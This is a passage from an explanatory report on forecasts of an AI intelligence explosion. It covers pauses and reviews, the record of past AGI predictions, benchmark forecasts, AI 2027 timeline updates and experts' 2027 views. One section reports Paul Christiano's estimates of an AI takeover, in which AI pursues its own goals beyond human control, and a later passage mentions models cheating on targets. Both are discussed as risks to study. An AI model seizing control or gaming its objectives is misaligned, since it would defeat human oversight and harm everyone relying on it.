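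Delaying a release does less to slow the loop, because the company can keep using the model for its own research. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Only a limit on training or internal use would have slowed the company's research directly.

Regular approvals could slow the loop much more than occasional pauses. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If people needed four weeks to review each new generation before the next run could start, a year of 100-day runs would produce 2.9 generations instead of 3.7, and a year of 30-day runs would produce about 6 instead of 12. A fixed review period slows a faster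 loop more, unless the company lets AI do the reviewing or skips the review.

Competition gives companies a reason not to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories accept that no company can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic argued that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping.

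A binding rule for all the leading companies could delay an intelligence explosion for as long as governments enforced it. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He had just agreed with Chinese President Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, but sharing information does not limit how fast anyone trains the next model.

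## How earlier forecasts of imminent transformation turned out

People have been predicting human-level machines since the 1950s, and some expected an intelligence explosion soon after such machines arrived. Nearly all the predictions of sudden transformation whose dates have passed were too early. Recent forecasts of AI test scores, however, have mostly been too low.

### Predictions from 1957 to 1993

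Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. His most quoted prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no machine came close by either date.

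Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. But even if machines were better at every job, people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs where machines outperform them least. Simon's expectation about jobs makes his economic forecast more modest but hardly changes his technical one.

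I. J. Good, who set out the classic argument for an intelligence explosion, kept moving the date. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 Good guessed that an explosion in science would come in 1978. By 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the 1962 guess.

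The earlier forecast closest to today's one-year claim appeared in *Life* magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky said the machine would reach genius level a few months later, and that a few months after that "its powers will be incalculable". Other researchers told Darrach that this timeline was somewhat wishful and that 15 years was more likely. Both deadlines, 1978 and 1985, passed without such a machine.

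According to Muehlhauser, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal of Darrach's article and, in an interview published in 1997, called the quotation attributed to him "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the robot project that Darrach visited, said the article described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is therefore poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

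Minsky's own writing was optimistic but less precise. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation might mean 25 or 30 years, and people can disagree about what "substantially" requires, but few would say that anyone had solved the problem by 1997. Minsky later claimed to have agreed with the AI pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The upper limit is so distant that no one alive today could see this forecast prove too early.

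The best-known predictions from this period were also more optimistic than most researchers' views. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

Later forecasters allowed more time. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was confident in 1988 that computers would have "humanlike abilities by around 2010", but they did not. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

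In 1993, Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. No such intelligence existed by 2023, but someone could argue that the means did, if today's chips and training methods turn out to be enough. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. That forecast is easier to check, but it has four years left.

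### Claims made since 2020

Recent claims often come from people who run AI companies, and many are about events only a year or two away. In the table, "missed" means the event had not happened by the forecast date, even if it happened later.

| Who and when | Claim | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | Missed |
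| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Early automated AI researchers in 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI at the level of Nobel prizewinners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |

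AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Altman's claim as a miss. That is harsh, because Altman said only that it might happen, and coding agents were earning a lot of money by the end of 2025. Whether Amodei's claim was right depends on whose code counts. AI did not write 90% of the world's code by September 2025, but it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

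The website lists five settled forecasts and marks one as correct, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One in five is not a useful success rate, because the sample is tiny and drawn from the loudest predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is even less suitable for measuring success, since it leaves out predictions that came true.

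### The study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected the predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI or something similar.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He replaced a range with its midpoint, so 2020 to 2040 would count as 2030. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median answer. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligent or partial AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

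Predictions made at about the same time often differed by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One common explanation is that predicting AI in about 20 years makes a researcher's work seem relevant, with little risk that the forecast will fail during the researcher's career. Another theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, fit the data poorly. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

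The study's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts make almost identical predictions, came from misreading a spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column that Armstrong and Sotala thought identified experts recorded how each prediction was made. "Expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's intuition. Five people, including Good and Moravec, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

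Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. The familiar lead time of 10 to 25 years accounted for 54% of predictions by researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 47% by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were more than 75 years ahead.

Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the collection comes from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. When *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) summarised the data, AI Impacts knew of no other public predictions apart from surveys. The pattern may therefore reflect the habits of a few groups. It is also weak evidence about one-year forecasts, which are soon proved right or wrong, unlike forecasts that always put the event 20 years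 away.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2025, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how fast AI improves. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by AI researchers, company leaders, the public, superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and Todd.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
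|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
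| Year AI solves a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most about the two tests but still expected far too little. The forecast for FrontierMath reached 97% only in 2030. Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type mathematics problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

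Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their six-month forecasts as six to 18 months would have worked well. By the same rule, a one-year forecast would mean one to three years, but nobody has tested the rule on a claim as large as an intelligence explosion.

Forecasters made a similar mistake about METR's time horizon in the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

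The same institute has studied accuracy across a wider range of subjects. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Four concerned AI milestones:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
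|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the full set of questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a program that simply extended the existing trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the program either.

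The largest surprises came in mathematics and competitive programming, so Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI needs some qualification. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 in an earlier survey was about right on benchmarks. The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, expecting a top score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the best was 81%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

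### AI 2027 and its authors' changing dates

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after more results came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

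The overall grade averages predictions that varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only 2.5 points. OpenAI's annualised revenue slightly beat the forecast of $18 billion, and Todd reports that Anthropic's had reached about $65 billion by September 2026, well above the $38 billion that the scenario forecast for the largest AI company. Giving each prediction equal weight, instead of each category, raises the February grade from about 65% to a mean of 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse measure.

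At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start about a year late, in December 2027, and last 17 months instead of about a year, ending in May 2029. The scenario placed the takeoff between the start and end of 2027, which were 21 and 32 months after its publication. At the slower pace, those intervals become 32 and 49 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the takeoff further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, before accounting for AI's help with research.

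But progress in 2025 tested only the scenario's early stages. The scenario's most dramatic claims are about how much progress accelerates once AI does most of the research. That acceleration might not happen, even if a company is on schedule until then.

The team has moved its own forecasts for the Automated Coder both later and earlier. The term means AI good enough that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI 2027* showed it arriving in early 2027, which its authors considered the most likely date, though the most likely date can be earlier than the median. In December 2025 the team moved its dates later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved them earlier.

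| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two years earlier over eight months, partly because he cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

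In a simple calculation, such choices together move the forecast date by two years. In April 2026 the best model had an 80% horizon of an hour and a half. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon requires 12 doublings, which take 66 months at the slower rate. Reaching a one-year horizon requires 10.4 doublings, which take about 42 months at the faster rate. Kokotajlo's actual model allows for faster growth and so gives earlier dates, but it also depends on judgements about how long the horizon needs to be.

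METR's November assessment of Anthropic then surprised the team. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it a 1.7-times speed-up due to AI alone. Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. On this measure, events were now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, and the team now expected automated research in 2027.

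A surprise of that size is a good reason to reconsider a model. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% confident in the August model, which gave the result a 4% chance, and 10% confident in a faster model, which gave it a 40% chance. The August model's weight would now be 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.036, and the faster model's would be 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040, so the forecaster should slightly prefer the faster one. But this calculation assumes METR's estimate is correct, so a large change in the forecast depends on an uncertain measurement at one company.

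### How both errors can happen at once

Forecasters can underestimate progress on every benchmark and still predict transformation too early. One reason is that a benchmark measures one kind of work, while a transformation depends on many developments. If it required six independent developments, each with an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date, the chance of having all six by then would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The chance would be higher if the same advances in AI drove several of them, but it would still be below 80%.

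People also choose tests that measure less than they hoped. Muehlhauser quotes a history of AI in which early researchers believed that a machine that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Computers eventually beat the world champion but still could not do most human work. Similarly, a model can score 94% on FrontierMath and still fall short of what an employer expects from a new employee.

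The shape of a typical benchmark curve explains some of the forecasts that were too low. Todd admits he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If the odds of a correct answer double every two months, a model that starts at 2% reaches 4% after two months, 25% after eight months and 84% after sixteen. A forecaster who saw the first step and expected two more points every two months would predict 18% after sixteen months.

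Forecasts about physical work have made the opposite error, expecting progress too soon. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI researchers' forecasts from a survey published in 2017. The researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best people by mid-2021, but none had done so when the magazine checked. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study were also too optimistic about climate technology. They expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the plants captured 0.01 million. These few examples don't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that people underestimate how long it takes to build things and put them to use.

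The two errors also come largely from different people. Superforecasters, whose predictions were furthest below the actual benchmark scores, did not predict an early transformation. Newspapers and websites tend to repeat the boldest claims, while the accuracy studies survey large panels. Correcting every forecast in the same direction would therefore be wrong.

In the 2022 study, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. So we can't use accurate benchmark forecasts to decide whose long-range views to trust.

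### What a base rate can show

A base rate is how often similar events have happened before, and it gives a starting point for judging a new claim. Suppose someone says in December 2026 that an intelligence explosion will happen within a year. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed in the eighteenth century, turns a record of successes and failures into a rough probability:

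probability = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

There have been no successes, so the result depends entirely on what counts as an attempt.

| What counts as an attempt | Attempts | Probability of success next time |
|---|---|---|
| Each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which launched AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% |
| Each failed prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's collection | 15 | 5.9% |
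| Each year since the deep-learning advances of 2012 | 14 | 6.3% |
| Each year since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 17% |

The last figure comes mostly from the formula, which gives a 50% chance before the first attempt. The second figure counts predictions with many different lead times, so it estimates the chance that the next prediction of this kind comes true by the date it names. The formula also treats attempts as independent, so ten company leaders who repeat the same forecast in the same year should count as roughly one attempt.

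Given these rates, a confident announcement is weak evidence by itself. Anyone who trusted the many past announcements because they were confident would have been wrong every time. But the record would be an unbroken run of failures in any year before the first intelligence explosion, including the year just before it. The absence of successes therefore adds no evidence beyond the length of the run.

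The rates also apply only if conditions stay the same, and an important one has changed. In 1970 no machine could do AI research, so the loop that Good described could not start. Now AI does a substantial part of the research at leading companies. Earlier failures are therefore weak evidence of how strong the loop is today.

New evidence can raise the starting probability. If the recent evidence from AI companies is ten times as likely when an explosion is less than a year away as when it is not, it multiplies the odds by ten. A starting probability of 1.4%, or odds of 1 to 71, then rises to 10 to 71, or about 12%. A starting probability of 6.3%, or odds of 1 to 15, rises to 10 to 15, or 40%.

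The factor of ten is only an example, and nobody knows the right figure. Faster research at one company would also be likely if AI gave a large but limited boost, which limits how large the factor can be. Earlier researchers also thought they had strong evidence. In 1970 Darrach reported that a program could beat all but a few of the world's best checkers players, and that another would probably beat the masters at chess in four or five years.

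## Who expects what in 2027, and how they get there

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project predicted that AI will probably take over AI research in 2027. They expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that year, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

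In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo had given an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the largest reason for the change. The team published its update quickly and said the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### The methods behind the November forecast

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date for an SAR |
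|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps improving at its recent rate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Productivity reports | Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up per ECI point | Each extra point helps research more than the last | July or December 2027 |
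| Tom Davidson's simple model | A software explosion happens | Sometime in 2027 |
| Full model, filtered | AI's effect on research matches METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model produces many possible histories, each with different assumptions about, for example, how fast AI's research taste improves. The team kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026, then took the median SAR date. Such histories were rare in Kokotajlo's August version, so the February date rests on extreme outcomes of a model that had just made a poor prediction. In a typical surviving history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The date moves later if the histories must also show only a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The team's overall forecast is rightly later than February.

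The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on METR's report or on what Anthropic has disclosed about its own research. An error in either would shift several dates at once. Davidson's model can't be evidence for a software explosion because it assumes one. Some of the simpler methods could also give dates that are too late, because they leave out the speedup from further automation.

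### How a small change in growth moves the date

For their August forecast, Lifland and colleagues used a simple method to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. They subtracted 1 from the speed-up, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI is no help, and then calculated how long the remainder takes to double. The same method can be applied to the overall pace of AI progress.

With a speed-up of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, the remainder grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. A tenfold pace, which would clearly count as an intelligence explosion, requires a remainder of 9:

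doublings needed = log₂(9 / 0.7) = 3.7

At 3.3 months each, these take just over a year, which leads to November 2027. The table shows what happens if the estimates are slightly different.

| Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | Doubling time | Tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 months | July 2027 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.3 months | November 2027 |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.9 months | May 2028 |
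| 1.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 months | February 2029 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 10.3 months | January 2031 |

If the May figure was 1.3 instead of 1.2, the explosion would come after 2027, and nobody can measure AI's effect on research that precisely. The last row derives its November figure from METR's estimate for all developers instead of Anthropic alone, which moves the date by more than three years. These dates also assume exponential growth. A straight line through 1.2 and 1.7 doesn't reach a tenfold pace until 2035.

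### Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, which works on keeping AI systems under human control. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says he speaks as a private citizen. His November statements cover different periods and events, and news reports have made them easy to confuse.

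| Occasion | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture in Toronto, 9 November | Three years | "High risk" of an AI takeover | None stated |
| Same lecture series | Three years | Takeover: near 50% | AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Podcast, 16 November | One year | Takeover: about 10% | None stated |
| Same podcast | One year | Takeover: significantly more than 10% | Developers go ahead at full speed |
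| Same podcast | One year | Superintelligence: about one in three | Development does not slow down |

According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be against the US military. The near-50% figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), and the podcast figures come from Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026).

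Christiano therefore thinks superintelligence within a year is less likely than not, even if nobody slows down. Dividing his 10% by his one in three would not give the chance that superintelligence leads to a takeover, because only the one in three assumes no slowdown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that the recent mathematical results and METR's findings changed Christiano's view. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he expects to take at least months, possibly six to 12.

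The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was an important reason Patel's estimate changed. Patel now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months.

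The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised not to see something close to an SAR by the end of 2028 (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, but that it is also a mistake to give it no meaningful chance.

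### The September paper

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September, has an unusually wide range of authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. It reports that some experts think AI research could be fully automated within a few years, and finds preliminary evidence that an intelligence explosion could follow, but it does not forecast one in 2027.

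Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that those issuing the warning consider an explosion far from certain. They list limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs as possible obstacles. They still want governments to act before the evidence is conclusive, because there may be too little time afterwards. Their proposals include placing auditors inside AI companies, limiting how fast AI ability can increase and preparing ways to shut down dangerous experiments.

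### Sceptical replies

Karthik Tadepalli, who had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article, replied to the AI Futures Project in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli argues that extra chips for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as a main cause, but not experiment compute. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without additional help from AI. A company also has a good reason to give its researchers more chips as they become more productive.

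Tadepalli also doubts the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report in informal polls. If output grows with the square root of headcount, making researchers seven times as fast is worth having 49 times as many of them. Even with a sevenfold gain, then, about 2% of Anthropic's researchers using its best models could match the output of the full staff without them. That would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models.

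OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, the remaining 60% would need to work 1.3 times as fast to make up for the loss (√(1 / 0.6) = 1.29). Tadepalli calculates that this would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, but thinks the true effect is somewhat larger. The comparison leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and Anthropic may use AI more effectively than OpenAI. Still, people are less likely to answer carelessly when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

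Google's recent progress also counts against the idea that AI assistance decides who leads. According to Tadepalli, Google's public models were far behind its rivals' six months earlier but are now competitive, even though its internal models were probably weaker. It is also evidence against a leader quickly pulling away, though Google's large supply of chips may also have helped it catch up.

Ramez Naam objects that AI horizons are far shorter inside AI companies than on benchmarks. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores, while the companies' own data imply only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam also addresses possible replies, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even if those replies explain part of the gap, success on tidy tasks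 is a poor guide to when AI can run a whole research programme.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a software explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo put it above 50% in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), but the two agreed that a 20% chance is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027 he expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

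### Expert panels

In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047, in both cases assuming it happens this century. Respondents answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

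These dates are compatible with an SAR in 2027, since AI could take over AI research long before it can replace lawyers and managers. But they conflict with the forecast for TED-AI. A system that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also beat 90th-percentile professionals in nearly every such occupation, so the panel expects the easier milestone about two decades after the forecast date for the harder one.

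METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), an older and much smaller survey, asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what would follow from automating AI research. The forecasting experts thought progress would more likely than not become three times as fast if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. A survey of 18 people can't show what most forecasters believe, but it does show that people can agree on automation and still disagree about what happens next.

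### Why the forecasts differ

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions that people often combine: AI takes over AI research, this quickly leads to superintelligence, and superintelligence then quickly transforms the world. Someone can accept the first and reject the others. Tadepalli points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report does not show how easily an SAR would lead to TED-AI.

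People who trust METR's judgement can treat the doubling of Anthropic's pace as solid evidence. Because of Anthropic's redactions, others have to rely on a much weaker public case. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

**Loop strength.** Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about how likely a software explosion is. Naam thinks the loop is still far too weak to sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is close, but only moderate evidence that it would lead to an explosion. A modest rise in AI ability has recently produced a large rise in research labour, which suggests the loop is stronger than he had assumed.

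**Bottlenecks.** Davidson argues that a doubling of the pace mostly rules out the view that a chip shortage would have prevented any large speed-up. It does not rule out a shortage that becomes serious later. Patel and a critic, Cindy Wu, disagree about whether AI researchers can measure their own success. Wu argues that much of the work lies in turning vague aims into targets that a model can't cheat on. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. These measures would help a system improve its general learning ability, but they don't show how soon it could do every expert's job.

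The AI Futures forecast assumes no large deliberate slowdown, so its probabilities are higher than the overall chance that these systems will arrive. If TED-AI has a 50% chance without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 40%. A long pause in 2027 would also leave the forecast untested. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he says few people share his view.

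Many of these forecasters have an interest in what others believe. Anthropic is selling shares, and investors may pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own improvement. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a pause and an international agreement, and early dates make both look more urgent. Erdil works for a company that a pause would restrict. Statements that go against the speaker's interest therefore deserve extra weight. They include OpenAI's figures showing how short its models' horizons are on real work, and Christiano's call for AI companies, including the one whose foundation he helps govern, to stop improving their algorithms.
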